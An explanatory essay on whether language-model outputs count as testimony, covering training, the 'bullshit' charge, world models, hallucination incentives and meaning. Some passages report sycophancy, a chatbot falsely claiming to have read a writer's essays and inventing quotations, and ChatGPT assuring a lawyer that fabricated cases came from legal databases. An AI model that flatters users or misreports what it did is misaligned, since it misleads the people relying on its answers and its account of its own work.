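# Testimony, Assertion and Trust in the Outputs of Language Models

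## Learning from what others say, and how a language model comes to answer

In philosophy, testimony is a person's statement to others, spoken or written, that something is true, offered as a source of belief. The term is broader than in law and includes history lessons and directions from a stranger. The epistemology of testimony is the part of the theory of knowledge concerned with when someone may believe something because another person said it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new case for the field because they answer questions in fluent sentences that look much like one person telling another something.

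One example is the sentence "Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood." Lithium is a medicine that steadies mood, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller sold without a prescription. A patient who takes lithium might hear the sentence from a pharmacist, read it on a package leaflet or get it from a chatbot, and it is true in all three cases. DDInter's *Interaction between Ibuprofen and Lithium carbonate*, a drug interaction database entry, classes the interaction as major and gives the likely mechanism: drugs of ibuprofen's type reduce blood flow through the kidneys, which then remove less lithium from the body. The rise matters because a useful dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one. Medsafe (2017), New Zealand's medicines regulator, described a 72-year-old woman with impaired kidneys who was stable on lithium and other medicines until adding a drug of this type led to fatal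 lithium poisoning.

A patient may have different reasons to believe the same sentence about lithium and ibuprofen when it comes from a pharmacist, a leaflet or a chatbot. The pharmacist studied drug interactions and will have to answer to somebody if she is wrong. The leaflet has no single author, but a manufacturer wrote it and a regulator approved it. *PRIADEL 400MG TABLETS* (2017), the British leaflet for one brand of lithium, lists ibuprofen by name among other medicines. The patient's reason to believe the chatbot is harder to identify.

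Many people now get information from language models. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey that the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism ran in August and September 2026, in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Three quarters of those who asked it factual questions trusted the answers. This figure covers only people who chose to ask, and it measures their confidence, which may not match the quality of the answers. Only 21% gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% cited speed and ease. One in five American adults say they use chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans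 and AI 2026* (2026).

### Dependence on the word of others

People have long relied on sources they cannot check. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, asks whether a person knows anything entirely without help. Almost everyone has learned from other people that the earth is round, that people think with their brains, and even when they were born and who their biological parents are. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge, perhaps the only one that could give people as much knowledge as they think they have. They disagree about how and when it works.

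The lithium sentence shows how long a chain of testimony can be. The patient cannot measure the effect of a painkiller on her own blood before deciding whether to take it, so she asks the pharmacist. The pharmacist has probably never measured it either. She learned it from a teacher or from a reference work that drew on published case reports such as *Ibuprofen-induced lithium toxicity* (Bailey, Stewart and McElroy, 1989). The doctors who write such reports rely on laboratory staff for the figures. Nearly everyone who knows the fact today is many steps removed from the blood samples that support it.

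Philosophers use a few terms to describe what passes along such a chain. A belief is a state of taking something to be true. The patient who accepts that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, and puts the ibuprofen back on the shelf, believes it. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as, roughly, justified true belief. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. It is distinct from truth, and a belief can have either one without the other. If a patient believed that ibuprofen raises lithium levels only because she dreamt it, her belief would be true but unjustified, and nobody would say that she knew. If her usually careful pharmacist misread the screen and told her that ibuprofen lowers the level, she would have a justified but false belief.

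A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Suppose the patient finds out that the pharmacist was thinking of a different medicine when she answered. This doesn't change whether the sentence about lithium is true, but it removes the patient's reason for believing it. Similarly, finding out that a chatbot's answer cited a journal article that doesn't exist would weaken her reason for believing the rest of the answer.

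Reliability is the share of a source's claims, of a given kind and in given conditions, that are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, so a single figure for the reliability of what people say would be of little use. The same holds for programs. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that one of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google's highlighted answer was 1503, which is correct, and ChatGPT's was 1802. One question is too few to measure reliability, and the ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. But even a thorough test on the dates of paintings would not help a patient judge a program's answers about drug interactions.

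A speech act is something a person does in speaking, such as asserting, asking, warning or promising. The pharmacist who says the lithium sentence to a patient across the counter asserts it, and probably warns the patient too. An actor playing a pharmacist on stage says the same sentence without asserting it or warning anyone.

### From training text to an answer

An output is the text that a language model returns. Several stages of work produce it, and some could do more than others to make the lithium sentence depend on the facts about kidneys.

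Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. As Heersmink and colleagues explain, the model receives a sequence of words and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the predictions are good enough. The model can learn about drug interactions this way without anyone entering a table of them. Texts in which "ibuprofen" and "lithium" occur close together are often leaflets, database entries or advice pages like the one from NAMI, an American mental health organisation, which warns lithium patients about cold remedies that contain ibuprofen. A model cannot predict such pages well without picking up the connection.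 In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the information stored in a model's weights parametric knowledge, and a user can draw it out by asking.

Pretraining therefore does link the answer to the facts, though indirectly. Doctors observed patients and wrote down what they found, other people repeated it, and the developers fitted the model to the repetitions. According to Hill, a user can learn from a chatbot's response what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful to the extent that those people are coherent and diverse. She also holds that a chatbot does not keep track of information about the world. This is hard to reconcile with Marchal and colleagues' description, unless she means only that the model contains no list of propositions marked as true. On either account, the link is no more reliable than the writing the model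 was trained on. Where few people have written about a drug, or many have copied the same mistake, the model can produce a false sentence that is as fluent as a true one.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions. Given the lithium question, it might write four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of material. They usually show the model examples of good answers first. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, or from software. Marchal and colleagues describe using other language models as judges, which score answers against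 a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) in fields where correctness can't be checked automatically.

Whether fine-tuning ties a model's answers more closely to the facts depends on whether the scorer can tell true answers from false ones. A pharmacologist with a reference book will reward the true answer about lithium. So will a scorer using a rubric with the line "mentions that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels", because whoever wrote that line knew the fact. A rater with no medical training and only a minute to spare can reward only what reads like a good answer, and a false answer may read as well as a true one.

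The company that deploys the model then adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. A pharmacy chain might instruct its chatbot to discuss only medicines and to refer questions about dosage to the staff. The chain can also use the prompt to supply facts, such as its own list of drug interactions, or to have the model look things up before answering. It can also use the prompt to steer answers towards its own brand of painkiller. Nothing in the prompt checks whether the answer is true.

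Many chatbots also search the web or use other programs while they produce an answer. Heersmink and colleagues, writing about the first generation, contrasted ChatGPT, which had no access to the live web, with Google's Bard, which did. In a typical search, the model generates a query, the search software returns passages from web pages, and the model generates its answer with those passages added to its input. For any single answer this is the most direct of the ties, because the wording depends partly on a particular page, perhaps the DDInter entry, which the patient can open and compare with the answer. The page may still be wrong, and the model may still attribute to it a claim it does not contain.

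Neither the model nor the pharmacist tested a patient's blood, and much of the model's pretraining data is the same literature that she learned from. If the chatbot's sentence gives the patient a worse reason for belief, or a different kind of reason, then distance from the evidence cannot fully explain the difference.

### Whether the theories apply

Do theories of testimony cover a model's outputs? If not, what should a reader use instead?

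The answer depends in part on what testimony is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady. A speaker testifies only if the statement is evidence for what it states and the speaker offers it as evidence; the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly; and the statement bears on an open question and is addressed to people who need evidence about it. The pharmacist meets every condition. Critics find the definition too strict because it implies that a hopelessly unreliable speaker does not testify at all, when it is more natural to say that he testifies badly. The definition is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Its answer is relevant and goes to someone who asked for it, but it is unclear who, if anyone, offers it as evidence.

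Jennifer Lackey's definition seems to leave more room for counting a model's output as testimony. She distinguishes two senses of the term. In the speaker's sense, a person testifies by performing an act of communication with the reasonable intention of conveying some information through its content. In the hearer's sense, it is enough that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey that information through its content. A patient might well be reasonable in taking a chatbot's answer this way. But both senses require an act of communication, and whether a model performs one is part of the dispute.

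The leaflet shows that testimony need not come from one person who believes every word of it. Deborah Tollefsen's example, which the encyclopedia retells, is a report on world population that a United Nations commission of 47 members issued in 2002. The members had divided up the work without telling one another their findings, so before the report came out, none of them believed, or had the evidence to believe, certain claims that combined the results for several regions. Yet the commission seems to have told its readers those things. So the fact that no individual had a chatbot's sentence in mind beforehand does not by itself prevent it from being testimony. Still, the commission consisted of people who had done the research and jointly issued the report, and it is not obvious what would play their part for a sentence generated by a model.

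Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions like those of humans. They set that dispute aside and follow the reliabilist tradition in epistemology, which holds that a system's outputs can be justified if it tracks the truth reliably, even if it doesn't understand the truth. This makes a chatbot look more like an instrument than a speaker. People form beliefs by reading thermometers, for example, without treating the readings as testimony. Heersmink and colleagues group beliefs based on language models with beliefs based on instruments, but they note that users can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and challenge its mistakes.

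Plausible text is text that people would be likely to write in the context, whether or not it is true. "Ibuprofen can lower the level of lithium in the blood" is plausible in this sense, though false. A signal is a feature or act that carries information because it occurs more in some states of the world than in others. If a chatbot returns warnings about drug combinations mostly when the drugs really do interact, its warning about ibuprofen is a signal, and the patient can learn from it even if nobody has told her anything. An assertion is the speech act of presenting a claim as true, for which others can hold the speaker to account. The pharmacist's sentence is all three, but assertions and good signals do not always occur together. A habitual liar's assertions are poor signals, and a good thermometer gives excellent signals without asserting anything.

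## How plausible text is produced and what it owes to truth

In pretraining, a formula called the loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, given all the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss L, and less probable tokens add more. The training algorithm changes θ to make L as small as it can over the whole training text.

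Suppose each word is one token and the model has reached the words "If you take lithium, remember that ibuprofen can". In this invented example, it gives "raise" a probability of 0.55, "increase" 0.35 and "lower" 0.02, with the rest spread over other words. If the text is a leaflet that continues with "raise", the token adds −ln 0.55, or about 0.6, to the loss. If the text is a student's muddled notes and continues with "lower", the token adds about 3.9, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make "lower" more likely after similar words. The formula has no term for whether the leaflet or the student is right. Over a large body of text, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each continuation.

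How often people write something is different from how likely it is to be true. After "ibuprofen can", the words "raise" and "increase" make equally true sentences, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35 because a writer has to pick one. Neither number is the chance that ibuprofen has this effect. The prompt can also make a false continuation more probable. After "Find the mistake in this sentence: ibuprofen can", the most likely next word may well be "lower". Many true statements, such as "ibuprofen does not turn lithium into lead", have almost no probability of appearing anywhere because nobody has a reason to write them.

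The two quantities are still correlated, because people who write about drug interactions mostly try to get them right. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they checked independently. Suppose each writer is right nine times out of ten, and a reader starts with even odds on whether ibuprofen raises or lowers lithium levels. If one writer says it raises them, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour. If three writers who checked independently say so, the odds become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If two of the three copied from the other, the odds are still only 9 to 1, but three texts count towards the training loss in both cases. So a model's probabilities are better evidence on a question that many doctors have studied than on a claim that hundreds of websites took from one press release.

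Chance also affects which text is generated. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. In the example, "raise" is 27.5 times as likely as "lower" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the ratio is squared, to about 756, and at 2 it falls to its square root, about 5. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that each token drawn also constrains the ones after it, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. Once the software has drawn "lower", the most likely continuation may be an explanation of why ibuprofen lowers lithium levels, because that is how such a text would continue.

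### The charge of indifference

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit, in the technical sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. On Frankfurt's account, as Wyatt sets it out in *Output first*, a person bullshits by asserting something while indifferent to whether it is true and intending to hide that indifference from the audience. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, where he is indifferent to the truth but lacks that intention. They hold that language models produce at least the soft kind.

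Hicks and colleagues argue that a model has no concern for truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, or something like them, they come from training it to produce text that reads like a person's. This applies to true outputs as well as false ones, so on this view a chatbot's correct sentence about ibuprofen and lithium would still be soft bullshit. They prefer this term to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods, because "hallucination" suggests a faulty perception, whereas the model produces its false sentences in the same way as its true ones.

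A lack of intentions is not enough to make a model's output bullshit, since a thermometer has no intentions either and nobody calls its readings bullshit. Hicks and colleagues can answer that a thermometer does not produce something that looks like a person's attempt to inform. That is a fair difference, but their argument then depends on the output's misleading appearance instead of on indifference to truth.

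David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, whose objections Wyatt reports, add that a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, while it is disputed whether a model could care about anything. They also point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent is misleading. They think the verdict should be more selective, which Wyatt illustrates with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five nonexistent articles on theories of truth. In the other, Claude writes a referee's report on a draft article and identifies real flaws that the author had missed. Both outputs are bullshit on the account of Hicks and colleagues.

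Slater, Hicks and Humphries defended their view in a paper summarised in the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025). Critics had complained that the term makes the technology sound human, departs from Frankfurt, misleads people about how useful chatbots are, and is worse than the alternatives. The three philosophers grant that these complaints deserve answers but find none decisive. They may be right about the word, but that doesn't settle whether a model fine-tuned for correctness is still indifferent to truth in any sense that matters to a reader. The answer depends on what the fine-tuning does.

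Wyatt's own proposal concerns only the output. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented reading list fails this test, while the referee's report passes it. Wyatt argues that tracking the truth does not guarantee a pass, using an example from Florian Cova in which a waiter describes sardines in oil as the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence. An expert could have guessed the dish from that name, but it did not help the customer decide what to order. The proposal sorts outputs sensibly once somebody has checked them. But a patient who asks about lithium has not checked the answer, and a lucky guess would pass the test as easily as a well-founded answer, so the process that produced it matters more for her purposes.

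### Models of discourse and models of the world

Magnus goes further in *On trusting chatbots*, arguing that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world that the discourse is about, so it could not possibly have a concern for the truth. An instruction to answer truthfully only adds more words to the input. Magnus mentions two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

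Magnus compares the problem to chess. A model trained on everything people write about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer, because its representation of the board is mixed up with all the talk about chess. It would be better to build a chess program around the board and the legal moves.

An experiment with another board game, Othello, is evidence against this picture. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-type model, Othello-GPT, only on the written moves of Othello games. They gave it neither the rules nor an image of a board, and it learned to predict legal moves with few mistakes. The researchers then used probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to recover which player's discs stood on which squares. Probing alone could not show whether the model used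 this information. But when the researchers altered the activity to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit it, so the model was evidently using its representation of the board.

Magnus accepts that the evidence for an internal model of the Othello board is compelling, but argues that it does not apply to chatbots. Li and colleagues trained their model only on game records, while a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the history of Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which may influence the move it recommends. If a chatbot does have a model of the board, Magnus says, it is a virtual model inside a model of all discourse.

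This reply concedes a lot. If the model of the board determines the move, someone who wants a legal move has no reason to care whether that model is part of a larger model of discourse. The remaining question is how often other material interferes, which can vary by subject and by chatbot. Magnus's point about quotations and citations is stronger. They have to match a particular source exactly, and the reliable way to get one right is to look it up. Many chatbots can now do that, so they no longer have to rely on the model's weights alone.

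Since Othello-GPT, researchers have asked what would make an internal state be about something outside the text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that this depends on what the state was selected to respond to. Coelho Mollo and Millière are responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the castaways' messages and begins to answer in their place, without ever having seen a coconut or a tree. Its replies seem to be about nothing, and a language model seems to be in the same position. On their account, however, a model's states can be about the world. Suppose developers reward factually correct answers about drugs, and an internal state survives the training because it distinguishes drugs that raise lithium levels from drugs that don't. That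 state then has the function of tracking a fact about drugs, and the sentences it helps to produce are connected to that fact. In limited domains, they argue, pretraining alone may select for such states, because tracking the world is sometimes the best way to predict text about it.

They do not claim that a model has any conception of truth or falsity. So Magnus could be right that a chatbot has no concern for truth but wrong that it has no model of anything but discourse. Philosophers who accept internal world models also differ over how good they are. In the *Book of Abstracts* of the Conference on Philosophy of AI, Eliot Du Sordet argues that models have real difficulty representing the causes of their inputs, as opposed to the inputs themselves, and attributes this partly to how people use language in the training text. Du Sordet does not think that the difficulty is inherent to language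 models or that they would need a body to overcome it. Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon are more doubtful and argue that researchers have not found the kind of representations that beliefs would require, either with probes or with interventions.

Even a good internal model of drug interactions can go out of date, or be wrong from the start. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) therefore separates whether a model's states are about the world from whether anything can correct them. Reynolds calls an output answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. A model that works from its training text alone can have derivative answerability. For example, doctors once noticed and corrected mistakes about lithium, the corrections entered the literature, and some of their effect survives in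 the model's weights. But if researchers discovered something new about ibuprofen this morning, the discovery would have no path into the model's answers. Live answerability requires such a path, such as a search tool that retrieves the current database entry.

Corrective control also requires that new evidence reach the system, that the check be sufficiently independent of what it is checking, that the system be able to locate the discrepancy, and that the revision improve the output. Asking the same model whether it is sure is not a very independent check. Running code that the model has written is much more independent, because a failed test does not depend on how convincing the code looks. Reynolds gives the example of a sentence reporting that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, which is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated laboratory test but weakly answerable when a model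 produces it because such numbers fit that kind of report.

The account also predicts that having a model compare several of its own answers should help mainly where the trouble is incoherence, and that retrieving documents should help where the trouble is a missing record. Training on people's preferences should improve how well answers fit the conversation before it improves how well they fit the facts. Reynolds says it would count against the account if every such measure improved every task about equally. Unlike the charge of bullshit, the account points to something a reader can find out. A patient can often see whether a chatbot has looked anything up, even though she cannot tell whether it has any concern for truth.

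### Fine-tuning, guessing and the rate of error

The prediction about preferences fits findings on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to produce what the user would like to read. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, and repeat users' misconceptions. This happens partly because raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints him. Fine-tuning on such ratings can weaken the link that pretraining created between a chatbot's output and the facts.

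Stone and Stojnić examine one bad case at length. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It returned lavish praise without retrieving the texts. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it returned an assurance that it had read every word, along with quotations that were not in her essays.

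Sycophancy cannot explain every error, since models also get things wrong when the user has no opinion. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave a more general explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to OpenAI's summary, which Wyatt quotes, models hallucinate because training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The paper has one argument about pretraining and another about the tests developers use afterwards.

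The argument about pretraining links generating false statements to failing to recognise them. Imagine a sorting task in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and the sorter has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and invalid otherwise. A model that matched its training text and hardly ever generated errors would sort well, because it would give high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. It follows that where good sorting is impossible, a model of this kind must generate errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

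generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (a correction)

The correction is small when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often such statements occur in the training text. If the best possible sorter mislabelled 10% of statements about a group of obscure drugs, a pretrained model would get at least about 20% of them wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

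Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to tell from falsehoods. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from her name, so a model whose training text contained the date once or never can only guess. According to Kalai and colleagues, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It is much less likely to get the lithium sentence wrong, because that sentence occurs in many texts and fits a pattern, since several related painkillers have the same effect. The proof still allows for a program that makes no errors because it answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise returns "I don't know", but such a program would predict ordinary text poorly.

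Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. The paper also argues that this happens too rarely because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help a model's score, as it would for a student on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Developers compete on these tests, so they have reason to prefer models that guess.

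Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for a test should state a confidence threshold t and a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1−c) × t/(1−t)

and this is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. Take a threshold of 0.75, so that an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is right 60% of the time on questions like the one at hand can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, and does better to abstain. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives the same answer an expected score of +0.6. At a confidence of 0.9 answering pays under both rules.

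OpenAI's summary of September 2025 included results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Right-or-wrong grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With one point per correct answer and a penalty of 3 points per error, o4-mini would score −201 on a hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56. Answering "I don't know" to every question would score 0, which is higher than either. OpenAI has since replaced these models, and error rates on questions chosen for difficulty reveal little about how often models are wrong about well-documented drug interactions. The comparison does show that a model's readiness to guess can change a lot while the share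 of questions it answers correctly stays about the same.

This weakens the charge of indifference in one respect. The next-token loss does not measure truth, but developers choose what to reward afterwards. If they penalise false answers, truth affects what the model produces, to the extent that the scorer can detect falsehood.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

An error rate presupposes that outputs can be false, but a string of characters without meaning is neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs have no meaning. They hold that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions.

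Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment seems to depend on which she had in mind. If she thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, they expect that most people would judge what she said to be false, even though the other reading would make it true. Pronouns and words like "tall" raise the same problem, since a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. They then extend the point to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

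The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are modest. A speaker need not be able to put them into words, as long as her concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, leads her to say "bat". They argue that language models lack even this. The software that splits text into tokens is built for efficiency, without regard to where meaningful units begin and end, and the model predicts those tokens throughout its training. The software turns "bat" into the same numbers whichever bat the writer meant. Nothing in the numbers marks them as language, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans.

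On this view, there is no fact about whether a chatbot's sentence concerns lithium the medicine, lithium the battery metal, or anything at all. The sentence is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like writing. Readers supply a meaning by treating the sentence as if a competent speaker had produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and add that people can gain knowledge this way. A patient who reads the sentence as a warning about her medicine may form a true belief that protects her.

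Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaning requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the outputs are meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept it and attribute intentions to ChatGPT. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, for people as well as chatbots.

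Their evidence comes largely from mistakes. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false, because "rats" keeps its meaning even though the speaker never intended to use it. Similarly, a doctor means to text his child a reminder about a school test, "the test at 4pm", but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If meaning required a matching intention, she would have been wrong to think the message meant anything.

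According to Stone and Stojnić, a sound is the word "rats" because of the process that selected it. A speaker's brain activates an entry in a store of words, and that entry's history leads back through other speakers to the word's origin. They argue that a language model does something similar. Its training text comes from people who used the words, and the network forms different internal patterns for "racket" near "tennis" and "racket" near "din". They compare the model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

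Stone and Stojnić are more convincing on the point about numbers. "Bat" starts as the same numbers in every sentence, but the network then combines them with those for the surrounding words, and studies that Stone and Stojnić cite find that models distinguish quite fine shades of a word's sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a difference in internal patterns is not an intention. That is true, but a slip of the tongue is not intended either, and it still has a meaning. Sita's case does not settle the matter, because the word her brain selected matches her intention. A slip is better evidence, because the speaker intends one word but says another, and the meaning is that of the word said.

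Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which is harder to assess. They imagine a community that writes exactly the texts we write but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so, they argue, its outputs are not sensitive to meaning. This shows that the weights alone do not fix what the words mean. But Stone and Stojnić do not need them to, because on their account the meaning comes from the conventions and history of the words, which would differ between the two communities. A photocopier would also produce identical pages in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. They say the difference is that a copier preserves what the author meant, whereas a model composes new sentences that no author meant.

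Pronouns are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain, since the meaning of "she" is not fixed in advance, and most philosophers think that the speaker's intention decides whom it refers to. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of grammar and conversation decide. For example, readers stumble over "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", and hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though it is obvious whom the writer must have meant. Stone and Stojnić acknowledge that theirs is a minority position. The sentence "Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood" contains no pronoun and depends much less on who is right.

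Much of the everyday criticism of chatbots also assumes that their outputs mean something. Guinzburg could object to ChatGPT's invented quotations only because its answer meant that the lines were in her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can describe the same failure as a string that is false on its most natural interpretation, and the error rates on SimpleQA would be the same under either description. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome. They also consider meaning a modest requirement, since a sentence can be meaningful and true even if the chatbot itself didn't mean or assert anything by it.

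## What a signal is and what an answer's wording tells the reader

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". In "Those spots mean measles", the spots are evidence of a disease, and it would be contradictory to add "but he hasn't got measles". Grice called this natural meaning. In "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", a passenger can add without contradiction that the conductor is mistaken. Grice called this non-natural meaning and explained it by the speaker's intentions. The conductor intends others to believe that the bus is full, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe him partly because they recognise it.

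One of Grice's examples shows why the last condition matters. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would draw the same conclusion if he had found the photograph on the floor. But a drawing of the same scene would give Mr X no reason to believe anything unless he took the man to be trying to tell him something. A printout of a patient's lithium level is like the photograph, and the pharmacist's sentence about ibuprofen is more like the drawing.

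If a chatbot has no intentions, it means nothing in the second way, but its answers could still be evidence, as spots are evidence of measles. The answers would rarely have natural meaning in Grice's strict sense, which allows no exceptions. A signal can have exceptions, so spots that go with measles nine times out of ten are still a signal of measles.

A signal can occur without an assertion. Trembling hands can be a sign of too much lithium, so a doctor can learn from a patient's tremor even if the patient has told her nothing. An assertion can also fail to be a signal. If a shop assistant tells every customer "That's fine with your other medicines", he asserts something each time, and a customer who comes to harm can blame him for it, but his words carry no information about any particular combination of drugs. Often one utterance involves both. A pharmacist may assert the lithium sentence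 after a long pause, and the pause signals doubt whether or not she wants the patient to notice it.

### What keeps signals honest

The philosopher David Lewis used a simple game in *Convention* (1969) to explain how arbitrary signs come to carry information. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Suppose a pharmacist puts a red or green sticker on each bag, and the customer either asks about the medicine or takes it without asking. Both score 1 if the customer asks when there is a dangerous interaction or doesn't ask when there is none, and 0 otherwise. If the pharmacist uses red for interactions and customers ask only when they see red, both score 1 every time, and neither could do better by changing habits if the other didn't also change. The opposite code would work equally well. But the game can also settle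 into a state where every bag gets a green sticker and customers ignore the stickers.

Lewis's players are rational and have expectations about each other, but Brian Skyrms argued in *Signals* (2010) that much simpler players can arrive at a working code. If there are two equally likely states, players will learn such a code just by tending to repeat whatever worked before. With more states, or states that are not equally likely, they sometimes get stuck with a code that uses the same signal for different states. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states, and on this account even bacteria send signals. So a language model would not need intentions for its wording to become a signal. It would be enough for training to reward confident phrases in right answers and penalise them in wrong ones.

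The pharmacist and the customer in this game want the same thing. When a sender could gain by misleading the receiver, something else has to keep the signal honest. One possibility is cost. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can be a signal of ability even if students learn nothing useful, provided that it is harder for less able people to get. Say a degree raises lifetime pay by $50,000, and the effort of getting it is worth $30,000 to an able student and $70,000 to a less able one. Only the able student comes out ahead, so employers can infer ability from the degree. In general, the signal separates the two groups when

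cost to good senders < benefit < cost to bad senders

Punishment can keep senders honest even when a false signal is easy to send. If a false signal brings a gain of $100 and the sender has a 5% chance of getting caught, any fine above $2,000 makes lying lose money on average. Honest senders pay nothing unless someone fines them by mistake.

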